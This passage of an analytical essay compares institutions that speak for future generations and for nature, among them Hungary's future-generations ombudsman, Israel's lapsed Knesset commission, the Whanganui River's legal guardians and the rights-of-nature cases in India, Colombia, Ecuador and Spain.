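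This makes the commissioner partly a delegate of present residents, so he could be accused of counting their wishes twice. The defence is that the authorities had not properly considered many of these residents' wishes before. In Budapest's District 9, for example, the authority charged such a high fee for appeals that people could hardly object to a planned office park. After Fülöp complained, the environment ministry began changing the rules on fees.

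His office's values are easier to see in smaller matters. It rejected a complaint about the smell of a poultry farm in the village of Kissomlyó, reasoning that neighbours must put up with more from a traditional farm that supports a family than they would in a city. In the report, the office also regrets that some villages ban livestock to please tourists, and adds that animals belong to "the very essence of the village". Another commissioner might have given clean air more weight than livestock on the same facts.

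The office openly wanted to change people's values as well as their decisions. The report describes material growth as society's highest value and gives the commissioner a role in spreading different ones. A project called Pioneers of Sustainability supported nine communities that were trying to live by these other values. Such persuasion leaves the final choice with residents, but it used public money to promote one view of how to live.

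The office had little influence over major financial decisions. Fülöp criticised the 2010 state budget for neglecting public transport and sustainable farming, wrote to the prime minister and organised a conference, but parliament passed the budget anyway.

### From commissioner to deputy

Hungary's new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect on 1 January 2012. It merged the separate commissioners into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The ombudsman for future generations became one of two deputies, alongside a deputy for national minorities.

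Parliament still elects the deputy by a two-thirds majority for six years, but the commissioner, not the President, now nominates the candidate. Several powers also moved to the commissioner. The deputy can propose an investigation and take part in it, but only the commissioner can open one, petition the Constitutional Court, or ask the country's highest ordinary court to strike down a local rule.

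The powers to seek suspension of an official decision and to order a polluter to stop seem to have gone altogether. Neither is in the 2011 ombudsman law's list of the deputy's tasks, which Bándi reproduces. The deputy can still issue statements, comment on bills, address parliamentary committees and intervene in some environmental court cases.

In return, the post gained a place in the new constitution, which makes the deputies responsible for defending the interests of future generations. The old constitution guaranteed a healthy environment but did not mention future generations. Article P of the new one lists farmland, forests, water, native species and cultural artefacts as the nation's common heritage, which the state and everyone else must preserve for future generations. Debisso and Szabó argue that this allows the deputy to take up almost anything that affects the future, including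 education and public debt, though they think the office needs to be better established before it tries.

Fülöp resigned in 2012 because of the merger, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page by the merged office, AJBH. Four years later he told the Foundation that there had been an attempt to "totally eradicate" his office, that hundreds of campaign groups, religious organisations and some politicians had resisted it, and that the deputy's work continued his own. But he also said that Hungary's environmental authorities had lost funding and some of their independence, and that the protection they gave was declining.

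Marcel Szabó succeeded him in October 2012 and became a constitutional judge in 2016. Debisso and Szabó see considerable advantages in having the two officials work together, since a matter such as access to clean water concerns both the living and the unborn. They cite as a safeguard the rule that a commissioner who refuses a deputy's proposal must explain why in the annual report to Parliament. They add that no commissioner had ever refused to open an investigation the deputy wanted.

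That record may mean that the deputy could act freely, or that the deputy proposed only what the commissioner was likely to accept. Bándi, whom Parliament elected in February 2017, describes the change more neutrally. He says that the drafters of the constitution preferred one general ombudsman to several strong specialists, and that the first office had never been quite like a traditional ombudsman. Both men accepted the job after Fülöp gave it up, so neither is an impartial source.

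### The Constitutional Court and the nation's heritage

The weaker office had some of its greatest successes through the Constitutional Court. The court had ruled in 1994 that the state may not lower the level of environmental protection unless it must do so to secure another fundamental right or constitutional value. Article P gave the judges further constitutional grounds for protecting the environment.

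In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down an amendment that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without prior permission. Bándi had published an opinion on the danger to groundwater and health. The President referred the amendment to the court before it became law, and the court invited Bándi's views. He writes that the judges relied extensively on his argument.

The forest case shows how the new chain of command works. In 2017 Parliament considered an amendment to the Forest Act that emphasized the economic use of forests more. Bándi told several committees that he thought it unconstitutional, but Parliament passed it anyway. He then asked the commissioner to petition the court. In July 2020 the court annulled most of the provisions he had objected to.

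The 2020 ruling describes the state as a kind of public trustee that manages natural and cultural treasures for the benefit of future generations. This is trusteeship in the property-law sense of holding something for someone else. It resembles Weiss's planetary trust, but with the state as the main trustee. According to Bándi's summary, no economic interest of the present generation can override the common interest in this heritage.

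A rule of this kind limits what can justify weakening existing protection, rather than weighing the interests of the unborn against everyone else's. In the invented valley, if the law already protected the river, cheaper electricity could not justify removing that protection, however many townspeople wanted it. Keeping a hospital supplied might, because the 1994 test allows for other fundamental rights. The rule also leaves less to the deputy's personal taste, since two deputies with different ideas of a good forest would both have to resist a law that weakened its protection. But it preserves whatever level of protection Parliament had reached, sensible or not, and judges still decide what counts as a reduction.

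The court continued in this direction in June 2025, when it annulled a provision of Hungary's climate law. The judges reasoned that Article P can achieve its aims only if it covers the climate as well. Bándi welcomed this reasoning in a statement on the ruling, AJBH's *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye*.

The demotion may still have done harm. Only the forest ruling began with the deputy's proposal, since the President started the groundwater case. And although a constitutional court can strike down a bad law, it can't hire the inspectors whose loss worried Fülöp.

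### The post in 2026

Bándi was still in office when he commented on the climate ruling in 2025, but it is unclear whether he still holds the post at the end of 2026. His superior, Commissioner Ákos Kozma, left to become a constitutional judge, and President Tamás Sulyok nominated Imre Juhász, a former constitutional judge, to replace him, according to Sándor Palace's *Head of State nominates new ombudsman*.

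A new parliamentary majority then began to rewrite the constitution. In June 2026 it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, as Klubrádió reported in *Megszavazták az Alaptörvény-módosítást, Orbán soha többé nem lehet miniszterelnök*. A further amendment on 13 July removed Sulyok and made senior public office-holders subject to recall, according to Zádori (2026) in *Megszavazták az Alaptörvény-módosítást, benne Sulyok Tamás és Polt Péter eltávolításával*. It is uncertain whether the recall power applies to the commissioner and the deputies. If it does, a six-year term will protect them less than before.

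The amendment has already changed the court the deputy depends on most. It restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, and four of them, including the court's president, left on 1 September (Kovács, 2026, *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*). Their successors will serve nine years instead of twelve. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised the plan beforehand as rushed and lacking due process safeguards. The new judges may read Article P as generously as the old ones did, but they are not obliged to.

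### Israel's commission

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it for five years. The commission worked inside the parliament and could give its opinion on bills in most areas of domestic policy, though not on defence or foreign affairs.

Shoham could demand information from ministries and other public bodies. He was also entitled to reasonable time to prepare an opinion before a committee went ahead with a bill. He had no veto, and the Knesset could ignore his opinion.

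The right to ask for time in effect let the commissioner delay bills. As in the valley, this power was stronger when waiting would do the other side more harm. A bill with no deadline could easily wait a month, while a government hurrying to pass a budget might prefer to settle with the commissioner beforehand. Shoham gave opinions on subjects including the environment, health and education. It is hard to judge how much he achieved through the possibility of delay, because a minister who changes a draft to avoid a hold-up has no reason to announce it.

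When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and it later repealed the commission's legal basis. The usual explanations are that the commission cost too much and that members of the Knesset resented its interference in their work. An election that March had also changed the Knesset's membership, and a new parliament can leave a post empty without strongly opposing it, particularly if few of its members helped create it.

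Debisso and Szabó note that although Israel's commission no longer existed, a 2013 report by the UN Secretary-General still listed it, along with Hungary's institution, among eight national models.

### Do strong offices provoke their own abolition?

Israel supports the claim better than Hungary does. Legislators created an office that could slow their work, some of them disliked it, and they let it lapse at the first opportunity. Cost could also explain the decision, but it is hard to separate from resentment because people rarely consider an office expensive when they find it useful.

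The treatment of Hungary's other commissioners counts against the claim that Fülöp was demoted because of his strong powers. Tóth Ambrusné points out that he had stronger powers than the commissioners for minorities, data protection and civil rights. If those powers had caused his demotion, the weaker specialist commissioners should have kept their independence. But the minorities commissioner also became a deputy, and data protection moved to a separate authority. The reform removed all the specialist commissioners, which fits Bándi's explanation that the drafters wanted a single ombudsman. It also fits a less charitable explanation, that a government with enough votes to write its own constitution wanted fewer independent critics.

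The best evidence on the other side is Fülöp's account of an attempt to abolish his office. If someone singled it out, its powers may well have been the reason, though he does not say who made the attempt or why. But he also reports that the office survived in a reduced form because so many organisations defended it. An office that takes up hundreds of complaints and sometimes wins will gain supporters as well as enemies, and a weaker commissioner might have had fewer people willing to campaign for the post.

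The two cases also don't show that more powerful offices are more likely to be closed. Hungary's commissioner could go to court and Israel's could only request documents and time, yet Israel's office was the one that closed. Two offices are too few to establish a rule, and the sample is skewed because people who make this argument look for powerful offices that were closed or weakened. A fair test would also count powerful offices that lasted and weak ones that closed.

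A narrower version of the claim is better supported, which is that an office is in danger when the people it obstructs can also close it easily. Shoham's power to delay affected members of the Knesset, who could end his office by leaving it vacant. Fülöp mostly obstructed ministries, town councils and developers, none of which could abolish his office. Only Parliament could, and it needed a two-thirds vote, which protected him while the parties were divided. In 2010, one alliance won two-thirds of the seats. The deputy's place in the constitution depends on the same threshold, which the majority elected in 2026 has already met twice.

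## The Whanganui River and its guardians

New Zealand's Whanganui River has guardians because of a dispute about the past, not the kind of worry about the future that led campaigners in Hungary to want a commissioner. It is the country's longest navigable river and runs about 290 kilometres from Mount Tongariro to the Tasman Sea. The Māori tribes (*iwi*) and subtribes (*hapū*) along it regard it as an ancestor. Gerrard Albert, their lead negotiator with the government, gave that as the reason for making the river a legal person, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a website that tracks such laws.

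The law that did so, the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, also settled a legal claim. It contains an apology from the Crown, meaning the New Zealand state, and lists the wrongs the apology covers.

### The tribes' claim to the river

Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. From the mid-1880s the Crown cleared the river for steamboats and removed the weirs where the tribes caught eels and lampreys. Courts convicted some of the people who tried to protect the weirs. An 1891 law let a river trust sell gravel from the bed, and a 1903 law declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. The Crown also acquired more than 6,700 acres of tribal land along the banks to preserve the scenery.

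The tribes petitioned Parliament, and in 1938 they went to court. English law did not let them claim a river as a whole, so they had to claim its bed. The case passed through several courts and a royal commission and lasted until 1962. The tribes won several findings that they had held the bed under their own customs in 1840, but the Crown kept it. The Crown also diverted the headwaters into a hydroelectric project, the Tongariro Power Scheme, without consulting them.

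The tribes then took their claims to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty. In August 2014 they signed a deed of settlement with the government. Parliament's Māori Affairs Committee recommended passing the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, and Parliament did so in March 2017.

In return, the tribes agreed to close their historical claims to the river. No court may reopen those claims, although courts can still rule on how to interpret and carry out the settlement. Parliament could repeal the Act, but doing so would break a bargain that the tribes had kept, which gives the guardians some protection that Israel's commissioner lacked.

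### What the Act created

The Act calls the river Te Awa Tupua, describes it as "an indivisible and living whole" with both physical and metaphysical elements, and makes it a legal person. The river can now own property, sue in its own name and keep any damages. Albert told the district council in 2017 that legal personhood was an ordinary part of everyday life, the Whanganui Chronicle reported. Stone had made the same point about companies.

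The Act settles Stone's question of where a river's boundaries lie by defining the river to include its tributaries, connected lakes and wetlands, and the beds beneath them.

Four values, called Tupua te Kawa, serve as the guardians' mandate:

1. The river is a source of spiritual and physical sustenance.
2. It is one indivisible whole from the mountains to the sea.
3. The tribes have an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility for its health. The Act expresses this with a tribal saying, "I am the River and the River is me".
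4. The river consists of many streams and communities, which work together for its health and well-being.

The second value puts a holistic good into law almost word for word. A planner considering the last of ten weirs would have to think about the whole river, not only the harm from one more weir. But none of the values gives a figure for water flow or fish. The Act also defines health and well-being as environmental, social, cultural and economic, so a guardian could cite the same mandate to oppose a wharf that would harm eels or to support it because it would create jobs.

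Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's "human face". The tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and the environment minister nominates the other for the Crown. The nominators jointly appoint both for three years. Both guardians must act in the river's interests, so they are trustees for the river rather than delegates of whoever nominated them. However, they must report to the tribes, and they depend on the nominators for reappointment.

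Neither nominator can dismiss a guardian alone. Since 2022, a guardian whose term has ended stays in office until the nominators reappoint or replace them, so a government cannot leave the office vacant by letting terms run out, as the Knesset did. The Auditor-General audits the guardians, and a minister presents their annual report to Parliament. The Act has no tie-break if the two guardians disagree.

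A three-member advisory group, Te Karewao, supports the guardians but cannot make decisions for them. The trust that represents the Whanganui tribes appoints one member, the other tribes with interests in the river appoint another, and the local councils appoint the third.

A larger strategy group, Te Kōpuka, brings together people who use the river or make decisions about it. It has up to 17 members, of whom six can come from the tribes and four from the councils. The Department of Conservation, the Fish and Game Council and the electricity company Genesis Energy have one each, and the other four represent conservation, tourism, recreation and primary industries such as farming. The group must seek consensus, but if that fails it can decide by a 75 per cent majority, which is 13 votes if all 17 members vote. The six tribal members could therefore block a strategy by voting together, but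 they would need seven other votes to pass one.

The river has a fund, Te Korotete, to support its health and well-being. The deed of settlement fixes the Crown's contribution, which is distributed through competitive grants. The guardians make the final decisions after consulting the advisory group.

The Act also gave the river the Crown-owned parts of its bed and the Crown's gravel there, which the tribes had complained about losing since the nineteenth century. Privately owned stretches, roads, railways and existing structures were not included. Nobody may sell the transferred land, but the guardians can lease it for less than 35 years. Parts of the bed that were in a national park or reserve remain in it, and the same officials still manage them.

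### What the guardians cannot stop

Officials must take the river's status and values into account, but the strength of this duty depends on the kind of decision. A council writing a regional or district plan must "recognise and provide for" them, which means the plan has to contain something for the river. A council deciding on a single project under the main planning law, the Resource Management Act 1991, must "have particular regard to" them, which means it has to consider them seriously but can still decide against them.

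Either way, officials must state in the decision how they complied. They may treat the values as decisive but don't have to, so, as in the valley, each official chooses how much weight to give the river. The written explanation makes that choice a little easier to see.

The guardians' own powers depend on what someone wants to do.

| Activity | What the guardians can do |
|---|---|
| Taking, damming or diverting water, or discharging into it | Take part if the council decides that the project affects them, but not refuse |
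| Using riverbed that belongs to the river | Refuse permission in some cases |
| Using privately owned riverbed | Nothing as landowner, though they may join the planning process |
| Anything with an existing consent | Nothing under this Act while the consent lasts |

The Act does not give the river ownership of its water. *Fluid personality*, an article on the Act and Indigenous rights, argues that the settlement leaves past wrongs partly unaddressed because it still excludes Māori ownership of fresh water.

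The Act protects the hydroelectric diversion, as the last row of the table shows. It preserves existing consents and the existing rights of state-owned and partly state-owned companies, including Genesis Energy, which operates the Tongariro scheme. The second value describes a river that flows whole from the mountains to the sea, but the scheme takes water out near the top. In the Act, the Crown acknowledges that the diversion "remains a significant grievance" for the tribes. They accepted its continuation as part of the bargain, and the Crown credits them with "significant compromise and generosity of spirit".

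A council normally disregards a project's effects on anyone who has agreed to it in writing. But if the river's guardians agree to a project, the council must still consider the harm to the river. This helps protect the river from a guardian who is careless or under pressure from a developer.

### Dredging the port

The port at the river mouth had filled with silt after years without regular dredging. Its redevelopment, Te Pūwaha, was the first major infrastructure project to take account of the river's new status. The tribes lead it in partnership with the district and regional councils, the port, a boatbuilder and a training trust.

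*Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink, 2024) studies the port project and the strategy group as two cases of the Act in practice. At the port, a collective of hapū called Te Mata Pūau oversees how the partners apply the Act, and staff and contractors attend sessions on the four values. Under New Zealand's planning law, developers are expected to avoid, remedy or mitigate harm, but under the partners' own framework they are expected to restore abundance to the river. A developer who only limited the damage from dredging could meet the legal standard without meeting the partners' standard.

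The values also helped bring local knowledge into the project. Horizons Regional Council's *Further information* describes the council's work since 2019 with Te Rūnanga o Tūpoho, a tribal body that assessed the plans against the values and showed officials roughly where whale bones were buried.

The dredging is a better test of how much the values determine decisions. Whanganui District Council's *Te Pūwaha* (2022) invited residents to discuss using the dredged material to build a new ecological and recreational area. By August 2022 the council had consents for new wharves and a hardstand, a paved area for working on boats, according to Dredging Today's *Spotlight on Whanganui's Port revitalisation* (2022). A two-year consent to dredge around the wharves followed in early 2023.

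The port then wanted a long-term consent to dredge the whole basin and the bar at the river mouth. In a press release on the district council's website, *Support for dredging consent sought* (2024), the port proposed releasing the dredged material back into the main channel while the river was flowing out. The project's chair said in the release that the partners were committed to upholding the four values.

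By September 2025 the basin was within weeks of becoming unusable. An attempt to dredge it in August had failed, and the regional council approved a one-off change to the consent for emergency work. This time the conditions banned putting dredged material in the river. Contractors had to contain the silt behind curtains and truck the material to sites on land (Ellis, 2025, *Dredging green-lit to save Whanganui Port project*). Hapū representatives could halt the work if anyone breached the conditions.

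People who professed the same four values proposed returning silt to the river in 2024 and promised to keep it out in 2025. The difference may have good practical reasons, since the emergency work covered a small area and the conditions were partly meant to protect whitebait. Even so, no one can tell from the values whether a river is better off with its silt returned. An undated notice to mariners from LINZ, the government's land information agency, marks two active spoil grounds near the wharves, so the ban may not have applied to all the port's dredging.

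The hapū's power to halt work is the strongest that anyone exercises on the river's behalf in this project. It leaves little room for personal taste because it depends on a breach of written conditions. Te Pou Tupua are the river's official guardians, but neither Ellis nor Cribb and colleagues describe them as playing any part at the port.

Some organisations also have more than one role. The regional council that approved the dredging is a partner in the project, and the tribes that speak for the river lead it. The project's cost had grown from about $50 million in 2022 to $87 million by 2025, with $31.8 million from the government, so everyone involved had a lot to lose if the basin closed. None of this shows that they neglected the river, but an observer cannot tell from these arrangements what a guardian with no stake in the port would have said about the project.

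### A bridge and a late strategy

The guardians' power over the riverbed matters most when somebody wants to build on it. At Upokongaro, upstream of the city of Whanganui, the district council began building a cycle bridge without permission to occupy the space above the river, and the project stalled. The Act defines the riverbed to include this airspace, and in 2017 it had clarified who owned it.

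Albert described the dispute in an interview with Ellis (2022), *Gerrard Albert*, and denied rumours that the tribes were demanding a million dollars. He said the hapū had asked why nobody had consulted nearby villages, and that people at a public meeting then raised concerns about traffic speed, safe access to the bridge and the need for toilets. The bridge later opened. Ownership of the riverbed had forced the council to ask permission, but most of the improvements Albert listed were for people.

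This is Albert's version, and the council might describe it differently. If Albert is right, the Act changed what happened, but it is hard to see any guardian's personal values in the result, because any owner of the space could have made the same objection.

The strategy group has moved slowly. The Act gave it until late 2018, 18 months after the settlement date, to publish a draft strategy for the river. In April 2022 Albert, by then its chair, was still planning to take a proposal to local communities. The first draft was out for consultation when Cribb and colleagues published their summary in April 2024. They attribute the delay partly to the number of meetings members needed to stop thinking about separate interests and treat the river as a whole. A finished strategy would not bind the councils, but they must have particular regard to it and consider whether their plans need changing.

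Cribb and colleagues are hopeful about the Act. They found that authority was moving towards hapū and local communities, and they think the strategy could gradually change how planning works. They interviewed more than 30 people between November 2022 and January 2023. The Whanganui tribes' trust supported the work, and Miriama Cribb is a descendant of the tribes. The study is therefore a good guide to how participants understand the new arrangements, but weaker evidence that the Act changed decisions.

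### The river's condition

No measured change in the river's condition can be attributed to the Act. Four years after the Act passed, Ireland (2021), in *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa*, investigated whether it had influenced businesses, planners and government bodies. There was no earlier research on the Act's practical effects. Choi, in *Reimagining riverine rights*, observes that writers on the rights of nature have still paid little attention to whether guardians and legal personhood protect ecosystems in practice.

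Any effect of the Act on the water would be hard to detect. The Act left the diversion, existing discharges and private land rights in place, and these probably affect the water more than anything the guardians have done so far. A researcher would need measurements of flow, silt and fish from before 2017, and a similar river without guardians to compare. Floods and changes in farming would affect both rivers. A change in water quality alone would not show whether the Act had worked, because even a dirtier Whanganui might have become dirtier still without it.

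### Whose values the mandate carries

Critics can fairly say that the Act writes one people's view of the world into law. In the Act, the Crown acknowledges that the river's recognition is based on the customs and knowledge of the Whanganui tribes. A farmer in the catchment may see the river only as water, gravel and fish, but an official deciding on the farmer's application to draw water must consider a spiritual value that the farmer does not share. The third value also gives the tribes a special connection with the river that a family that has lived on its banks for a century does not have.

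The farmer objects to the mandate, and so to the people who agreed on it. This differs from a complaint about imposition, because two guardians who both applied the third value faithfully would add nothing of their own.

One reply is that the tribes lived by these values on the river before there was a New Zealand government, and maintained through more than a century of petitions and court cases that they had never willingly given up their rights. The law that the Act modified wasn't neutral either. A statute declaring that a riverbed has always belonged to the Crown rests on a view of what rivers are, and nobody asked the tribes whether they shared it.

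The other reply is that an elected government negotiated the settlement and Parliament voted for it. The farmer's representatives had a say, and a future Parliament could change the Act. Both replies are good answers to the question of who had the right to write the mandate, but they don't show that the river has metaphysical elements. A sceptic can accept the settlement as justice for the tribes without believing its description of the river.

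Cribb and colleagues go further, arguing that people should understand the Whanganui model as Indigenous law rather than as rights of nature. On that reading, the guardians speak for a whole that includes the tribes, who can disagree with them, and do not claim to report what the river itself wants. This eases the problem of finding values for a party that has none of its own. But it also revives the worry about double counting, because tribal members are already counted as residents and voters. A defender would reply that tribal members had hardly any say for most of the period since 1840.

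The political argument has mostly concerned co-governance, a loose term for arrangements in which Māori and public bodies share decisions. In 2022 David Seymour, leader of the ACT Party, called for a referendum on co-governance and the principles of the Treaty. In the interview with Ellis, Albert dismissed the call as "shameless politicking" and described the river's arrangements as "community governance", with the tribes as one part of the community, rather than co-governance.

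His best argument concerned the regional council, which sits in Palmerston North. By his count, only three of its members came from the Whanganui catchment, and they had to persuade eight or nine others before they could do anything for the river. The strategy group deals with one river, and most of its seats belong to people with a direct interest in it. He also rejected the idea that Māori wanted a veto over everything. He said councils existed to create a fair society, not simply to carry out the majority's wishes.

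The Act does mention the Treaty, contrary to Albert's claim. It describes the guardians' membership as reflecting the Treaty partnership, and the Crown's apology is for breaching the Treaty. Critics could also point out that nobody elects the strategy group, whereas voters can remove a regional councillor from Palmerston North, but elected councils still decide what to do about the strategy the group writes. The Act does not give the tribes the power to veto whatever they like, as some fear.

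Some Māori critics think those powers are the problem. In *The limits of legal personhood* (2026), the Māori scholar Simon argues that the river's settlement left the Crown in charge. Simon calls the arrangement "managed inclusion": the state praises Māori ideas and consults Māori people, but keeps the final decision. Simon also objects that the river becomes a legal subject only through human proxies whom the state has approved. Simon published this argument in September 2026, three days after Parliament passed a separate settlement of land claims for the tribes around the city of Whanganui. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Crown settles with Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui* (2026), that settlement included $30 million in financial and commercial redress, $15.5 million for reviving the tribes' culture, and the transfer of 27 significant sites.

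The limits on the guardians' powers support much of this. They cannot refuse a new dam because it takes the river's water, and they cannot change the existing diversion. Simon gives less credit to what the tribes have gained in practice, such as the lead role at the port and the hapū's power to stop the dredging. The expiry of the consents for the diversion will test both views. Under the present law, whoever decides on new consents must explain in writing how they had regard to the river as a single whole from the mountains to the sea, but may still let Genesis keep taking the water.

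## Other guardians of nature, and who appoints them

Whoever appoints a guardian strongly influences whom that guardian can safely oppose. The Whanganui River's tribes and the New Zealand government each nominate one of the river's two guardians. Elsewhere, judges, ministers or company directors have chosen them. In Ecuador nobody appoints a guardian, because anyone may go to court on behalf of a forest.

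### Three officials for the Ganges

In March 2017, the same month as the Whanganui Act, the High Court of Uttarakhand in northern India declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and their tributaries legal persons. Down To Earth's *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order declaring Ganga, Yamuna living entities* explains that the court treated the rivers as minors, so they needed someone to act as a parent. The court chose three serving officials. SCC Online lists them as the director of Namami Gange, the national programme to clean the Ganges, and Uttarakhand's chief secretary and advocate general. The advocate general, the state's senior lawyer, was to represent the rivers in legal matters.

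These guardians had official standing that few other advocates for a river have, but they also had a conflict of interest. If the state had licensed a factory that polluted the Yamuna, the river's lawyer would have had to sue the state, which was also their client.

Uttarakhand's government objected to the order. It told the Supreme Court that flood victims might sue the guardians, and that it was unclear who would pay the damages. The concern about damages is serious because a legal person has duties as well as rights. According to Bar and Bench, the government also complained that the rivers flow through other states, outside its jurisdiction.

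The Supreme Court suspended the order on 7 July. The guardians had held the post for less than four months, and two of the three worked for the government that wanted to end the arrangement. Nothing suggests that they stopped any projects, and nobody could have detected an effect on two such large rivers in that time.

### The Atrato's unpaid guardians

A year earlier, in 2016, Colombia's Constitutional Court gave rights to the Atrato, a river in the north-west where illegal gold miners dredge the bed and contaminate the water with mercury. The court also created a body of officials and residents to act as the river's guardians. ABColombia's *T-622*, named after the ruling's number, says the body includes the environment minister and 14 people from the Afro-Colombian and Indigenous communities along the banks. The 14 meet Byskov and Hyams's condition that a representative should have lived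 with the harm.

The guardians oversee how the government carries out the ruling, but the court gave ministries the orders that might stop the mining. The environment ministry had to write an action plan, and the defence ministry had to dismantle the illegal mines. The court also ordered a study of mercury in local people's blood. Unlike most campaigners, the guardians can press a government that is under a court order, but they have no force of their own to stop the dredging.

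The Independent reported that the community guardians do this work unpaid, and the guardians told AFP that they had received death threats. AFP also reported that the military had destroyed 334 illegal mining machines by mid-September 2024, although AFP reporters had seen mining rafts on the river that year. One guardian, Bernardino Mosquera, described land near his village as desert, where healthy trees and shrubs had grown a year earlier.

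The director of the local environmental authority says mercury levels in the water are safe, but Jose Marrugo, a mercury specialist at the University of Córdoba, says some villagers show signs of chronic poisoning. Ten years after the ruling, three UN human rights experts wrote to the government about its insufficient compliance, according to Associated Press' *UN warns Colombia over mercury contamination in Atrato River*. Even Earth Law Center, which campaigns for the rights of nature, acknowledges an "implementation gap" in *The Atrato River Was Given Rights*.

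I doubt that different guardians would have done much better, because illegal miners don't ask for permission. The power to refuse it works only against people who do ask, such as the council that wanted a cycle bridge over the Whanganui.

### Ecuador, where anyone may sue

In 2008, Ecuador became the first country to write rights for nature into its constitution. Article 71 lets any person or community ask the authorities to enforce those rights, so anyone in the country can act as nature's guardian. Kauffman and Martin (2023), in *How Ecuador's Courts Are Giving Form and Force to Rights of Nature*, counted 55 lawsuits that had invoked these rights by the end of 2022, half of them since 2019.

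For a long time, letting anyone sue on nature's behalf produced results only when the government brought the case. Morales Naranjo (2025) reviewed the Constitutional Court's decisions period by period in *Constitutionalism of Nature*.

| Period | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2018 | 10 from citizens and campaigners | Lost all 10 |
| 2008 to 2018 | 2 from the government | Won both |
| 2019 to 2022 | 10, of which municipalities brought 2 | All 10 in nature's favour |
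| 2022 to February 2025 | 3 | 2 increased protection, 1 challenge failed |

The court found violations of nature's rights in two other early cases, although nobody had brought them for nature's sake. In one, the farmers who sued were themselves polluting a river with their 600 pigs.

The third row counts a wide range of decisions as "in nature's favour". Two of those ten decisions only allowed local referendums on mining, and another struck down part of a seed law because of how legislators had passed it. A win is also not always put into practice. In 2023 the court approved a national referendum on oil drilling in Yasuní National Park, and 59 per cent voted to leave the oil in the ground. More than a year later, only one of the 247 wells had closed.

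The best-documented victory concerns Los Cedros, a cloud forest in the north-west where the government had licensed exploration by the state mining company, Enami, and its Canadian partner, Cornerstone. The local government of Cotacachi acted as guardian and lost in the first court. The provincial court then found that the state had violated the right to consultation on the environment, but not the rights of nature.

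The Constitutional Court of Ecuador took the case to set a binding precedent, and accepted Cotacachi's claim in *Case No. 1149-19-JP/20* (2021). Seven judges voted for the ruling and two abstained, according to Inside Climate News' *Ecuador’s High Court Affirms Constitutional Protections for the Rights of Nature*. The court held that mining would violate the forest's rights as well as people's rights to water and a healthy environment. It annulled the permits and banned all extraction in the forest.

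In *Are Rights of Nature Working?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), César Rodríguez-Garavito and Melina De Bona describe what happened next. Their team at New York University visited the forest twice, interviewed people involved and scored the government's compliance with each order. Mining stopped within a month of the ruling, and by June 2024 no mining equipment or buildings remained. The environment ministry did worse on the slower tasks, publishing a new management plan without enabling local communities to take part and doing little to change how it licenses projects elsewhere. Most of the guarding fell to a twelve-person scientific station that has monitored the forest since 1988.

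In Los Cedros, a guardian of nature clearly changed an outcome. The ecological evidence is weaker, because the study found that the forest was still rich in species and free of mines but did not compare counts of plants or animals from before and after the ruling. The ruling prevented damage that had hardly begun, so the best sign of success would be that the forest had not changed.

Anyone in Ecuador can sue on nature's behalf, so the country doesn't select its guardians, and judges determine which of them succeed. Citizens went from losing every case to winning nearly all of them under the same constitutional text. If a change of judges was enough to reverse the results, the judges seem to have imposed their own values.

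But the judges' independence, rather than their values, may explain the reversal. In 2018 a transitional council dismissed all nine judges for lack of independence, among other failings, and the new court could more easily rule against the government. The old judges may have cared as much about forests but been more afraid of the president.

Some evidence suggests that the judges' values mattered too. Two of the new judges, Ramiro Ávila and Agustín Grijalva, had done research on the rights of nature, and Ávila had served as a "prosecutor for the Earth" at a citizens' tribunal in 2014. But they needed three more votes on the nine-judge court to decide a case. The judge who led the work on the Los Cedros ruling later wrote, in *Rights of Nature and the right to a healthy environment*, that judges must examine the evidence impartially but ultimately rely on their own interpretation of the law.

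The new court did reduce this discretion for later cases about water. In 2021 it ruled on the Aquepí River, after officials had let a province divert 440 litres a second to irrigate farms elsewhere. As Kauffman and Martin explain, the judges set out how to measure a river's health from its flow, depth, sediment, water quality and the life it supports. They found that the diversion took more water than the river could spare in the dry season. The Whanganui's four values include no such standard, so two guardians with the same readings have more room to disagree.

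More than 60 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose in November 2025 to keep the 2008 constitution, and the court's next ruling on nature, in February 2026, confirmed that almost anyone may sue, according to the Center for Democratic and Environmental Rights' *Ecuador Constitutional Court* (2026).

### Committees for a lagoon, boards for a forest and a mountain

Spain's Mar Menor, a large saltwater lagoon on the south-eastern coast, suffered mass die-offs of marine life as farming and coastal building degraded it. After a citizens' campaign, the Senate voted 230 to 3 in 2022 to make it a legal person. Wilson reported in *Spain gives personhood status to Mar Menor salt-water lagoon* that its caretakers are local officials, citizens and scientists. The law also borrows from the Ecuadorian model by letting anyone go to court to enforce the lagoon's rights (Earth Law Center, *Spanish Lagoon Mar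 Menor Faces Initial Court Involvement and Constitutional Challenges*).

The nationalist party Vox challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court upheld it on 20 November 2024, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Spain Constitutional Court Case*. The lagoon's three committees were formed only at the end of May 2025, nearly three years after the vote, according to Connections by Finsa's *Do rivers have rights?*, an article in a company magazine. They propose measures, monitor and advise, so anyone who wants to stop a polluter still has to persuade an authority or a judge. *La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor* (2025) criticises the new bodies for overlapping with existing regional ones. It is too early to attribute any change in the water to the committees.

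New Zealand has used joint boards for two other places. Te Urewera, a forested former national park and the homeland of the Tūhoe people, became a legal person in 2014, three years before the Whanganui. Tūhoe and the Crown at first appointed equal numbers to its board, but Tūhoe now appoint six of the nine members. The board writes the management plan and decides on permits for many activities, so it can refuse proposals that the Whanganui's guardians could only argue against. The land changed owner and managers when it became a legal person, so any effect of the board on the forest is hard to isolate.

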